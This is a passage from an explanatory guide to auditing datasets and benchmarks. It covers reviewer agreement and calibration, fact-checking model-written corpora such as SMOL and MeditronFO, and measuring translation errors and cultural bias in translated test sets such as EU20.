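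Many disagreements between reviewers don't matter. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts answered 500 questions about cancer patients' records and agreed directly on 65%. An adjudicator settled another 29%, and the team excluded the rest, mostly because both experts had abstained. Of the adjudicated disagreements, 39% involved equivalent answers, 36% made no clinical difference, and 8% were clinically significant. A rule about which answers count as equivalent would have saved the adjudicator much of that work.

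The rule for combining reviewers' judgments can change a defect rate several times over, yet authors often don't report it. Klie and colleagues found that 34% of the labelled datasets they surveyed used majority voting and 14% had a skilled person decide. For 46%, the method was unclear or not reported.

### Discussion before and after the vote

Reviewers who talk before they judge may all make the same mistake, and their agreement is then no evidence that they are right. It is safer to have them judge first, as in *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026), a test of financial data extraction. Two financial experts reviewed a sample independently, and the team measured their agreement before they discussed their differences. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, ranged from 0.74 to 0.88. After discussion it would have been close to 1 and no longer a measure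 of independent agreement.

Discussion can change how reviewers interpret the criteria as well as how they score an item. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) describes a project in which people rated scenes of public spaces alone and then in small groups. Some groups reinterpreted the criteria or noticed different details, so their verdicts were not just averages of the members' scores. This may improve a verdict, but it also means that reviewers judge later items by a standard that nobody has written down.

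Seeing the majority's view may be enough to change people's judgements. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025) compared comments on personal disputes before and after a forum displayed the majority verdict, and found that the pattern of judgements changed. But many of the later comments came from newcomers, whose judgements may have differed anyway.

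*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), an experiment on language models, separates the causes of convergence better. The model judges were unanimous on 43% of cases at first. After a second look, still without seeing their peers' verdicts, they were unanimous on 84%, so most of the convergence needed no social influence. But when the judges saw randomly assigned labels presented as their peers' verdicts, about nine in ten of their changes went towards the label shown. People may behave differently, but it would be rash to assume that their peers' verdicts don't influence them.

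In a human panel, a senior or talkative member can have the same effect as a displayed majority. Having members write down their verdicts before the meeting is an easy protection, and it helps if the most senior person speaks last. Panels can also use discussion to produce rules instead of verdicts. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), groups of two or three crowd workers discussed items they had disagreed on and wrote guidelines for later annotators, who judged on their own.

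### Who the reviewers are and what they see

Authors know what an item was supposed to mean, which helps them catch mistakes. Contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of mathematics questions, had to write out their solutions, and several found mistakes in their own questions by doing so. But the same knowledge may lead an author to overlook an ambiguity.

Outsiders don't have that advantage or that blind spot if the organisers hide the expected answer. *HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models decide as a given character would, brought in four experts who had not helped to build it. Three chose answers without seeing the key, and all three matched it on 157 of 176 questions. For the other 19, the fourth compared the official answer with the alternatives and upheld it every time. She may have been right, since two of the three had chosen the official answer in each case,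 but it is easier to confirm an answer marked as correct than to overturn it.

Hiring an agency or a crowdsourcing platform to recruit reviewers means relying on someone else to vouch for them, as the unnamed Chinese developer did with its outsourced labellers. A short paid test on items with known answers is a simple way to check reviewers directly. Klie and colleagues recommend such tests and found them in 18% of the papers that used human annotators.

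The material that reviewers can consult limits which defects they can find. For *MisleadQA* (2026), two annotators answered three yes/no questions about each of 150 items, and 149 items passed every question from both. But the instructions told the annotators to assume that the source facts were correct and not to consult outside material. The result is therefore good evidence that the items followed the intended design, but it provides none about whether their facts were true.

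Translation reviewers need the source text to judge accuracy, but it can also make an awkward sentence easier to understand, so they should judge naturalness before seeing the source. The physics students had an AI-written preliminary review to refer to as they worked, which saves time but may bias reviewers towards its verdict.

### How categories change the count

Even the layout of the form can change a defect rate. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American crowd workers to five versions of a form for labelling the same 3,000 tweets, all with the same definitions. Annotators who saw "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" on one screen marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. Those who went through all their tweets for hate speech and then again for offensive language marked 33.5%. An auditor comparing two datasets should therefore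 use the same form for both.

Breaking a difficult yes/no question into steps can make reviewers more consistent. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) gave one group of annotators a legal definition of hate speech and a yes/no choice. Another group judged each comment in several steps, including whether it was negative, whether it targeted a minority and whether it contained a suggestion or threat. Agreement (kappa) was 0.54 with the yes/no choice and 0.69 with the steps, though the pilot had only 24 annotators.

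Severity grades separate a wrong drug dose from a misspelt street name, but reviewers agree less on how serious a problem is than on whether it is present. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in pretraining data, annotators used four-point scales. Their agreement on dialect, measured by kappa, was 0.36 and rose to 0.75 when the team merged the four points into two. Agreement on whether a text reinforced stereotypes stayed near zero either way. Merging grades works well when reviewers share a concept and differ about its degree, but not when they understand the concept differently.

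A "not sure" option records doubt that a forced yes/no answer would hide. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) argues for the option because such answers help to identify ambiguous items. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) points out that the project pays for these replies but gets no label from them. The auditors must decide beforehand how to count them. If reviewers of 400 items mark 40 as defective and 24 as unsure, the defect rate is 10% if unsure items pass, 16% if they fail, and 10.6% if the auditors drop them.

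Missing categories are harder to notice, because reviewers put the affected items somewhere else. With no code for correct but unnatural text, as in the 2021 web-corpus audit, one reviewer will pass the Swedish court verdict and another, also following the rules, will call it a mistranslation. Such a category can be large. In *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), experts corrected 112 questions about Islamic scholarship, and 82 of the corrections were rewordings to fix faults such as ambiguity or missing context. A rubric with only "right answer" and "wrong answer" would have had no category for these faults.

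### Calibration, revision and fatigue

The usual way to find such gaps is a calibration round, in which reviewers judge the same small batch independently, compare their answers and revise the rubric. Klie and colleagues recommend filling the batch with difficult cases and repeating the round until reviewers have no more questions. They also recommend testing the rubric on the people who will use it, since its designers may rely on knowledge they never wrote down. If a rule changes later, someone must reread the items judged under the old one. Only 22% of the papers in their survey mentioned a pilot, 10% mentioned revising the guidelines, and just one paper mentioned training experts. Experts need training too, because they know the subject but not the annotation form. The survey's single annotator spent over 100 hours on the work and made a second pass because the set of categories had grown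 during the first.

When reviewers keep disagreeing, it is often more useful to examine the items than the panel. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether chatbot answers met written criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, but differences in leniency between them explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a case raised the odds of disagreement about two and a half times, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Supplying the missing context should therefore reduce disagreement, though not dramatically, since most of it remained unexplained.

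Calibration can also wear off. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. After two training rounds on 65 tweets, they labelled the rest in seven batches of 500. Agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, although the overall figure was a respectable 0.76. Two of the three also produced increasingly long runs of identical labels, a sign that they may have been clicking without much thought. Speed did not explain the decline, because the annotators sped up most before agreement fell.

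Timing was the strongest predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first and last labels. The team links the growing gaps to university deadlines. But the closely timed labels came disproportionately from the early batches, when the students were fresh. Students working at the same moment may also have been in the same room, so the near-perfect agreement could partly reflect conferring.

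Tired reviewers can also contradict themselves. In *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025), the same evaluator sometimes marked an expression as an error in one translation but not in another, even though the team had merged the finer error types to lighten the work. Auditors can test for this by repeating some early items near the end. They should also randomize the order of items across strata, because if a panel reads all the Swahili last, the effects of fatigue will look like properties of the Swahili data.

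## Checking factual claims

Reviewers can often recognise a clumsy translation or a slur from the text alone, but they usually have to consult other sources to check whether a statement is true. This makes fact-checking slow, and its results depend on the sources they use.

### From a paragraph to a list of claims

The reviewer first splits the text into claims, each short enough to be true or false by itself. The invented paragraph about the Anglo-Zanzibar War contains at least four: the war took place on 27 August 1896, Hamoud bin Mohammed refused to leave the palace, the British ultimatum expired at nine in the morning, and warships then opened fire. She words each claim so that it makes sense alone, replacing "he" with a name and "that morning" with a date.

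She then looks for a source that could disprove each claim. A search for "Hamoud bin Mohammed 1896" will return many pages that connect him with the war, because he became sultan at the end of it, and a hurried reader could mistake them for confirmation. Asking who was in the palace during the bombardment is safer, since that question doesn't contain the answer she is testing.

Finally, she grades the claim and records her source and her reason. Her reason gives the correct facts instead of just the word "wrong", so that an adjudicator can check them and whoever repairs the text knows what to write. For example, an adjudicator can confirm "Khalid bin Barghash held the palace, and Hamoud became sultan afterwards" in a minute.

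If one of a paragraph's four claims is false, the error rate is 25% when auditors count claims and 100% when they count paragraphs. The choice matters most for long documents. If each claim has an independent probability q of being false, a document with k claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With q at 2%, this probability is about 10% for a document with five claims and 33% for one with twenty. A dataset of long articles can therefore have a much higher share of documents with errors than a dataset of short ones, even if its claims are just as reliable.

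### Five grades for a document

Many statements are neither plainly true nor plainly false. Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *SMOL*, describe a Google dataset for training translation models, part of which consists of 584 English documents written by a language model. Google had people grade each document for factual accuracy on this scale:

| Grade | When to choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
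| Not applicable | The text is fiction, unless it promotes a falsehood about the real world | A dialogue about road rage in the style of Ernest Hemingway |
| Not sure | A claim may be untrue, and checking it would take more than ten minutes | The sultan's cook fled the palace the night before the bombardment |
| No issues | All claims are accurate, though they may be out of date | Barack Obama is the US president |
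| Minor issues | There are small inaccuracies, or the text is misleading | The war injured one British sailor (with no mention of some 500 Zanzibari casualties) |
| Clear issues | There are clear factual mistakes | Hamoud refused to leave the palace |

The road-rage dialogue comes from the project's prompts and the Obama sentence from its rubric, while the Zanzibar examples are invented.

The rule about outdated statements suits a translation dataset, because a sentence about a former president is as useful for training a translation model as one about the current president. It would be a bad rule for data that trains a model to answer questions. Auditors of that data need a separate grade for outdated claims and a fixed date to judge them against. Without a fixed date, two reviewers working months apart could correctly give the same claim different grades.

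The ten-minute limit keeps the cost of the audit predictable, but it probably leaves some errors undetected. Claims about subjects with few published sources take longer to check, and language models also tend to make more mistakes about those subjects. The claims marked "Not sure" are therefore likely to include a disproportionate share of false ones.

### The SMOL audit

Google's researchers did not choose the 584 documents for accuracy. They combined about 600 topics with different tones, styles and formats to make varied prompts, and the model wrote eight responses to each. A program picked the two responses with the most varied vocabulary for each prompt. The researchers then went through more than 1,000 responses by hand, mainly to remove questionable or boring ones. A typical rejected response described its subject as "a complex and multifaceted problem". Removing such text makes sense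 for translation, but it may raise the number of factual errors, because vague documents contain fewer statements that could be wrong.

The audit covered every document, so its results have no sampling error. Three raters graded each document, giving 1,752 ratings, and explained every rating in detail with cited sources. Pairwise agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.82 to 0.87. That is high for fact-checking, though some of it may come from easy cases, such as a story about an Irish wake that raters can identify as fiction without looking anything up. Caswell and colleagues do not describe the raters' qualifications, so it is hard to say how well the raters could judge specialised claims.

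The dataset also labels each document "has errors" if any of the three raters chose "minor issues" or "clear issues", and "ok" otherwise. With agreement this high, the choice of rule probably makes little difference. Suppose that kappa is 0.85 for whether a document has an error, and that each rater flags 20% of documents. Two raters would then disagree on about 5% of documents, and all three would agree on about 93%. Requiring all three to flag a document would lower the reported error rate by about 7 percentage points, a much smaller drop than the one in Cecil and Freedman's study of medical answers.

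A more serious weakness is that the label "ok" applies not only to documents that three raters checked and found accurate, but also to short stories and to documents that all three raters marked "not sure". A developer who wants reliable factual text should therefore use the individual ratings, which are available as a separate file on the dataset page for Google's *smol*.

### One English error in up to 100 languages

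Professional translators put the documents into 100 languages that have little training data. An error in the English would normally survive translation, because the translators' job was to reproduce the text. How far it spread depended on the document's rank. The researchers ranked the documents by how much new material each added, and had more of them translated for languages with more speakers. Amharic, Cantonese, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba received all 584, while 34 languages, including Dinka and Kikuyu, received about 66 each. An error in a top-ranked document could therefore appear in about 100 languages, and one near the bottom in as few as five. The full set has about 27,000 translated documents, an average of 46 for each English original. Some errors went through two translations, because translators also translated the Swahili and Amharic versions into Arabic and Mandarin.

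Copying ratings from the English documents to their translations also greatly reduces the work of checking. The raters graded 584 English documents, and their ratings cover all 27,000 translations. For most of these languages, the result is the first factuality dataset of any kind. However, a copied rating is reliable only if the translation preserves the facts, and a translator may correct a mistake or add one.

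Auditors who didn't know about the shared originals could badly overestimate their sample size. If they read ten documents in each of the 34 smallest languages, they would have 340 readings but only about 66 different texts. The same few errors would recur, and the usual margin of error would be far too narrow.

The repetition may also affect training. When Caswell and colleagues trained a model to translate from all the languages into English as well, one pass through the data contained each English sentence about 115 times. The model overfitted and got worse at every language pair. That experiment measured translation quality, not factual knowledge, but a model could also learn a falsehood repeated 100 times in its training data. It is best to check the English before translation, when an editor can fix an error by changing one sentence.

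### Wrong answers and bad questions

Other training data needs checks that go beyond the truth of each sentence. Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, compared machine-generated data with human data across labels, preferences between two texts, instructions, simulated conversations and free text. In one of their examples, two simulated speakers try to make 24 from the numbers 6, 12, 1 and 1, using each once. After one failed attempt, they propose (6 + 1 + 1) × (12/4) = 24. The arithmetic is correct, but the puzzle has no 4, so a reviewer who checks only the equation will pass a wrong answer. A correct answer would have been 6 × (1 + 1) + 12.

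Preference data can contain a true answer and still train a model to give a false one, if the false one is ranked higher. In another example, the question is whether people in Korea under Japanese rule, which ended in 1945, watched a lot of *Iron Chef*, a cooking programme that began in 1993. One answer says they did not, and the other describes a Korean version that they watched. Human judges preferred the true answer, but a GPT model chose the false one, although its prompt included the correct answer for reference. An auditor therefore has to check which answer is ranked higher.

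The error can also be in the question. The answer to "What is the first treatment for malaria?" depends on the species of parasite, the region and whether the patient is pregnant. If a reviewer marks the stored answer as wrong, someone may replace it with another that is right only for some patients, when they should rewrite the question instead.

MMLU-Redux, a 2024 re-examination of a popular multiple-choice test called MMLU, sorted errors by type. Human experts first checked whether the question and options were clear. They then checked whether the question had no correct option, several correct options, or the wrong option marked as correct. They estimated that about 6.5% of all MMLU questions had an error, but in virology they found errors in 57% of the questions they examined. MMLU is a test set, but auditors can use the same categories for any question-and-answer data.

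### The MeditronFO corpus

Faults in a prompt can spread even further than faults in an English original. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical training corpus of 533,888 questions with answers. The language model gpt-oss-120b wrote about 338,000 of the questions, using three sets of prompts, and all of the answers. A poor instruction in one prompt could therefore affect well over 100,000 items.

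Before the final run, the team showed the draft prompts and some sample questions to a panel of four clinicians, whose experience included infectious disease, paediatrics, surgery and humanitarian work. Together, the clinicians rewrote the prompts. One draft told the model to avoid "controversial, outdated, or unproven treatments". They narrowed this instruction because a ban on outdated treatments could backfire in places with few resources, where presumably an older drug may be the only one available. They also removed US-centric phrasing, excluded low-quality sources from the medical guidelines that the model drew on, and dropped a requirement that questions, as well as answers, be evidence-based. They added instructions to include more context and a clearer course of illness, including where patients had travelled.

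This used four experts' time efficiently, but it could not measure how many items were defective. Models also don't always follow good prompts. This one wrote 16,131 multiple-choice questions without answer options, and for 30% of the guidelines it wrote 11 to 13 questions when the prompt asked for exactly ten.

The team relied on one clinician to check the items themselves. The clinician reviewed 60 from an earlier version of the corpus and rejected ten (16.7%). The team later gave the same items to two language models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, to see whether they found the same faults.

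| Fault | Flagged by the clinician | 95% interval | Also found by Gemini | Also found by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 6 of 60 | 5–20% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Hallucination (invented detail) | 4 of 60 | 3–16% | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Unsafe recommendation | 4 of 60 | 3–16% | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Ambiguous question | 10 of 60 | 9–28% | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

### What one clinician and 60 items can support

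The interval around the 16.7% rejection rate runs from 9% to 28%. That is enough to show that the early corpus needed work, and the ten rejected items helped the team see what to fix. The interval is too wide for most other purposes, because in a corpus of half a million items, the difference between 9% and 28% is 95,000 items. Six of the ten rejected items were synthetic exam questions, two were guideline questions and two were patient cases, but these numbers are too small to show which part was worst. To narrow the margin to 3 percentage points, the clinician would have had to read about 600 items, which would take 100 hours at ten minutes each.

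The interval also leaves out the clinician's own mistakes and strictness, which nobody can estimate without a second reader. Cecil and Freedman found that medical readers often passed text that an expert later judged wrong, so the clinician more likely undercounted factual errors than overcounted them. One clinician is also unlikely to know every field that a general medical corpus covers.

The comparison with the two models is even less certain. Both found half of the six factual errors, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. For hallucinations, the result of one out of four is compatible with a true share of anywhere from 5% to 70%. The models were better at detecting that something was wrong with an item than at identifying the fault. Gemini gave a low score on at least one clinical criterion to nine of the ten rejected items, and Gemma to eight.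 But Gemini also gave such scores to 17 of the 50 items that the clinician had accepted, and Gemma to 11. Some of those items may contain real errors that the clinician missed.

After the audit, the team regenerated answers that had been cut short and removed items whose answers never matched the marked one. It then had the models screen about 200 items from each of the corpus's four parts. Weighted by the size of the parts, Gemini flagged 12.2% and Gemma 9.7%. The error rates from the 60 items can't be used to correct these figures. If Gemini still flagged 17 out of every 50 sound items, it would flag about a third of a flawless corpus, nearly three times what it did flag. The lower figures may mean that the repairs worked, or they may reflect a different mix of items, since the new sample included questions from public medical datasets and the clinician's sample did not. The two models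 also disagreed: among the synthetic patient cases, Gemini flagged 26% for factual errors and Gemma 8%. Only another sample read by clinicians could show how good the final corpus is, and Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues report none.

To check marked answers automatically, the team had gpt-oss-120b answer each multiple-choice question up to eight times and dropped the question if the model never chose the marked answer. This removed about 42,000 questions (roughly 8%). Where the same model had written the question and marked the answer, the check tests only whether the model's answers are consistent, so a mistake it makes consistently will pass. Where people had marked the answer, the check may remove questions that are correct but hard. Gpt-oss-120b failed on 8.4% of these questions, while a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, failed on 5.6%, so the second model reached the marked answer on at least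 a third of the questions dropped from this group.

### Errors that reviewers tend to miss

Lecture slides from UMass Amherst show how fluent prose can make factual errors harder to notice. They compare several short biographies written in answer to a request for one of the actress Bridget Moynahan. One is about a comedian called Bridget Christie, and another gives Moynahan two birthplaces. An attentive reader could catch either mistake. A third is full of grammatical mistakes, which make it look unreliable whether or not its facts are right. The slides mark a fourth as the hardest to catch. It says in a fluent sentence that she is best known for *Grey's Anatomy*, *I, Robot* and *Blue Bloods*. Only *Grey's Anatomy* is wrong, and it is the sort of series in which she might have appeared. Splitting the sentence into three claims helps because a reviewer then has to look up *Grey's Anatomy*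 separately instead of trusting it because the other two titles are right.

A citation may look correct but refer to a source that doesn't exist, or the source may exist but not support the claim, so a reviewer has to open it and find the passage. Two web pages that agree may also have copied the same mistake. This risk is growing now that so many web pages contain AI-written text, because a search to check a claim that a model invented could return pages that repeat it. Reviewers should prefer sources that predate the text being checked or that had independent access to the facts, such as an archive or an official record.

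Checking a model-generated item against its source document tests only whether the item matches that document. In MeditronFO, the guideline questions had to be answerable from a single guideline, and 7,216 of the 14,192 guidelines came from one website, Drugs.com. An answer may match a guideline that is out of date or unsuitable for another country.

Sources can also disagree. Estimates of the Anglo-Zanzibar War's length, for example, range from 38 to 45 minutes, and a reviewer who has seen only one might mark a different figure as false. A panel vote can't resolve the disagreement, but a rubric can prevent this error by reserving "false" for claims that no good source supports and adding a grade for disputed ones.

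Reviewers may also lack the subject knowledge needed to check a claim. In *Soro*, Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot for schools in Tajikistan on 40,000 machine-written examples in subjects including mathematics, science and history. Native Tajik speakers checked several hundred of these, drawn proportionally from the subjects, for both language and factual correctness, but speaking Tajik doesn't by itself qualify someone to check physics. The reviewers corrected or removed the faulty examples they found. Liashkov and colleagues report a "low defect rate" but don't give the number. If eight examples in a sample of 400 had been faulty, about 800 faulty examples would have remained among those nobody checked.

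Omissions are harder still to find, because a list of claims contains only what the text says. An answer about giving paracetamol to a small child may be dangerous if it leaves out the maximum dose, even if every sentence in it is true. Reviewers in the MeditronFO audit could flag such an answer as an "unsafe recommendation", but only if they noticed the omission. It is more reliable for an expert to list what a good answer must contain before anyone reads the stored one. Whole subjects can also be missing. Reviewers could check every item in a medical corpus without noticing that it has no questions about snakebite, so someone also has to compare its contents with a list of the conditions that its users are likely to ask about.

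## Checking translated data for errors and bias

Reviewers can find a mistranslation by comparing the translation with its source. Translation bias runs through a whole dataset, so reviewers can often find it only by counting patterns across many items.

### Marking the faulty words

Many translation audits use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which reviewers mark each faulty stretch of words, called a span, and give it an error type and a severity. Suppose an English source reads "The British ultimatum expired at nine in the morning, and the warships promptly opened fire", and a machine produces the German *Das britische Ultimatum lief um neun Uhr abends ab, und die Kriegsschiffe öffneten Feuer*. A reviewer could record three errors:

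| English words | German words | Type | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the morning | *abends* ("in the evening") | Mistranslation | Major |
| promptly | none | Omission | Minor |
| opened fire | *öffneten Feuer* (the usual phrase is *eröffneten das Feuer*) | Awkward | Minor |

A major error changes the meaning or could mislead a reader, while a minor one leaves the meaning largely intact. Some projects weight the errors and add them up. If a major error counts for five points and a minor one for one, this sentence gets seven points. A passage with seven clumsy phrases and no factual mistake would get the same total, so auditors who care mainly about meaning should report major accuracy errors separately.

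MQM's accuracy types also include over-translation, which adds detail that the source doesn't support, and under-translation, which leaves the text too vague. Both are useful for recording bias.

### 225 passages in nine languages

In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) applied a shortened MQM scheme to EU20, which consists of five English test sets translated into 20 European languages with DeepL. The test sets are MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science), GSM8K (mathematical word problems), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues).

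The team randomly drew 25 passages in each of nine languages (Danish, Estonian, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Lithuanian, Romanian and Slovene), with a fixed quota from each test. One professional translator or linguist per language checked each passage for errors, marked and graded any they found, and wrote a corrected version with as few changes as possible. Requiring a correction is useful because a reviewer who can't improve a phrase may only dislike it.

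Four language models then marked the same 225 passages, as did xCOMET-XXL, a program trained to score translations and locate their errors. A mark counted as a match if its overlap with the linguist's covered at least 80% of the shorter of the two spans. In the German example, suppose a model marks *neun Uhr abends* and *Das britische*. The longer phrase contains *abends*, so it matches, and the other mark is a false alarm. The model's precision is 1 out of 2 and its recall is 1 out of 3. F1 combines the two:

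F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.40, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Annotator | Share of the linguists' errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | 0.55 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 32% | 0.28 |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 | 8% | 0.13 |

GPT-5.2 did best by a wide margin, but it missed more than half of the errors the linguists marked. Roughly seven in ten of its marks matched one of theirs. The matching rule is a little harsh because an omission has no position in the translation, so it can never count as a match, even if GPT-5.2 and the linguists both identified it. But GPT-5.2 still scored only 0.48 when the team counted shared characters instead of matching spans.

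GPT-5.2's score of 0.55 is hard to interpret because nobody measured how closely two linguists would agree with each other. GPT-5.2 would be nearly as good as a second linguist if two professionals would agree at 0.60, but far worse if they would agree at 0.85. The scores for single languages are even less certain. They ranged from 0.34 in French to 0.78 in Slovene, but each is based on only 25 passages and one linguist, and the Slovene linguist may simply have had rating habits similar to the model's.

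### When the source is at fault

One English ARC question in the suite has "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets". The German version faithfully reproduces the mistake as *terrestrische Pflanzen*. A reviewer focusing on the German is likely to call this a mistranslation, and the project may then correct the German but leave the error in the English and in every other language that copied it. Sometimes the translation hides a fault in the English instead, as when the odd phrase "rate of speed" became plain *samme hastighed*, "same speed", in Danish.

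To estimate how often annotators blamed the translation for faults already in the English source, Thellmann and colleagues had GPT-5.2 list possible faults in the English. They then measured the share of each annotator's marks that fell on words translated from those faults. The average was 8% for the professional linguists, 6% for GPT-5.2, 13% for Llama 4 and 14% for Mistral Large. GPT-5.2's figure may be too low because it made the list itself. Some of the marks may also be right, since a translation can make a bad source worse.

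A simple precaution is to have reviewers read the source first and record its faults separately, so that they aren't counted in the translator's error rate. The auditors can then send those faults to whoever maintains the original.

### What the errors cost

Some errors in EU20 made questions unanswerable. In a French question about morality, "wrong" became *faux*, which means factually false. The Danish translation of a science question changed a shorter stopping distance to a shorter stopping time, and the Slovene translation of a word problem changed feet to metres, which invalidated the calculation. In each case, a model that had solved the English question failed on the translation.

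To estimate the general effect, Thellmann and colleagues took 651 translated questions from three of the tests and about 5,000 answers from eight models. They compared translations with and without a marked error, allowing for language, test, model, faults in the English question, and whether the model had answered the English version correctly. When any of the four language models marked the errors, a translation error was associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 percentage points, or 6 to 11 points among questions the model had answered correctly in English. With xCOMET-XXL's marks, the overall drop was 4.6 points, with an uncertainty range that just reached zero. GPT-5.2 marked errors in the translated questions behind 63% of the answers, and the estimated drop based on its marks was 6.8 points, so the average loss over the whole set would be about 4.3 points.

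Software marked the errors behind these figures, and even the best annotator agreed only moderately with the linguists. Random mistakes in the marks would probably make the link look weaker than it is. But some questions may be difficult both to translate and to answer in a foreign language, and the comparison cannot fully separate that difficulty from the effect of the errors. The average also combines trivial slips with mistakes that ruin a question.

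The ranking of the models stayed almost identical when the team estimated what each would have scored without the translation errors. A developer could therefore use these tests to choose between models, but would underestimate all of them. The study did not test how much harm the same errors do in training data.

### An automated audit of the whole suite

Software can also check every item, as Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) did for all of EU20 in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*. They first looked for faults visible without knowing the language. Of 10,042 English HellaSwag items, 327 had empty answer options in at least one translation, probably because the options were sentence fragments that DeepL mishandled. The German version lacked 63 items entirely. In every language except English, the ARC questions meant as worked examples mixed the easy and hard halves of the test.

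A person reading only a sample could easily miss such errors. About 0.5% of the translated HellaSwag items had missing content, so a reader of 100 random items would have a 60% chance of seeing none of them. It makes sense to run these checks before paying anyone to read the translations.

The team then scored the translations with xCOMET-XXL and used GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 and Mistral Large to mark errors. They counted an item as clean if at least two of the three models marked no errors. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest median among the 20 languages.

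| Test | Length in words | xCOMET-XXL score | Clean items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 27–44 | 0.97–0.98 | 73% |
| MMLU | 38–59 | 0.83–0.94 | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | 58–88 | 0.79–0.92 | 65% |
| GSM8K | 73–99 | 0.80–0.90 | 57% |
| HellaSwag | 112–183 | 0.42–0.65 | 19% |

The same three models later scored between 0.13 and 0.23 when compared with professional linguists, and each found fewer than one in five of the errors. The shares of clean items are therefore poor estimates of quality. The ranking of the tests is more believable, because two different methods put ARC at the top and HellaSwag at the bottom.

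Differences in item length may explain much of that order, though. A HellaSwag item is about four times as long as an ARC item. If errors were equally common per word and 73% of ARC items were clean, only about 0.73⁴, or 28%, of HellaSwag items would be clean. The actual figure is 19%, so the fragments probably did cause extra errors, but far fewer than the raw percentages suggest. Auditors comparing datasets with items of different lengths should report errors per hundred words as well as per item.

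Thellmann and colleagues recommend using this kind of audit to decide where scarce human reviewers should look first. It seems well suited to that, since a rough ranking is enough to direct them to HellaSwag.

### A review that ended at 100%

A panel judged and corrected the translations in the Tibetan test set described earlier. Gao and colleagues tried two translation systems on questions from Chinese tests and chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two Tibetan language specialists and five annotators then reviewed its output twice.

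| Version | Expert approval | Subject score | Cultural score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 11.5% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.7% | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| After one round of repairs | 82.3% | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| After two rounds | 100% | 4.6 | 4.4 |

In one example, the experts corrected the term for a crop's growth period, removed a phrase that a multiple-choice question didn't need, and reworded an answer about crops that yield nothing. Both translation systems are now old, so the starting figures are weak evidence of how well current systems would do.

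The people who approved the final version had also corrected it and co-written the paper. The 100% approval rate therefore means that the team had no more changes it wanted to make. If its members all misunderstood a physics term, they would have put the mistake into the text and then approved it. The cultural score also reached only 4.4. If the scale runs to five, as seems likely, the experts still thought some approved items could be better.

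The early approval rates are more informative because the experts were judging someone else's work. To get an equally informative figure for the finished set, outside Tibetan readers could review 300 of its 22,963 questions, chosen at random and ideally mixed with some unrepaired ones. If they found no defects in the repaired questions, then by the rule of three the defect rate for the whole set would probably be at most 1%, or about 230 questions.

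### Imported subjects and viewpoints

Even if outside reviewers gave the set a perfect score, it would still consist mostly of Chinese exam questions. Gao and colleagues list its sparse coverage of Tibetan folklore, customs and regional knowledge as a limitation. Translators work sentence by sentence, so they keep the original writers' choice of subjects and their assumptions about what everyone knows.

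The same is true of the many test sets that derive from English. According to *Global MMLU* (2024), 28% of the questions in MMLU require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect, and 86.5% of those, or about 24% of the whole test, concern Western culture. Among questions about Asian culture, 59% are about India, with China and Japan at 17.9% each. A question about American constitutional law still tests knowledge of America, even when it is translated perfectly into Estonian. Training data can have the same problem. Instructions translated from English into Swahili might teach a model to explain how to file an American tax return.

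Translation can also remove local knowledge from a text. *From data to discrimination*, by Murat, Desforges and Duhamel, gives the example of a Japanese invitation to *hanami*, the custom of going to admire the cherry blossom. The translation tool Reverso translated the invitation as "Let's go flower viewing", which is literally correct but doesn't mention cherry blossom. An MQM reviewer could record this as under-translation.

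Reviewers may find imported culture hard to notice when it is the culture of most textbooks. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2's labels with people's on which questions depend on cultural knowledge. The model found 96% of such questions in tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages, but only 62% in a test of English origin. The labelling rules for the two sets differed somewhat, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. While developing the instructions, the team had noticed the model overlooking Western philosophical terms and details that assumed an American setting. A person who has seen American examples at school might overlook them too. It may help to ask reviewers which country's residents would find each item easiest, because they would then have to choose "none" explicitly.

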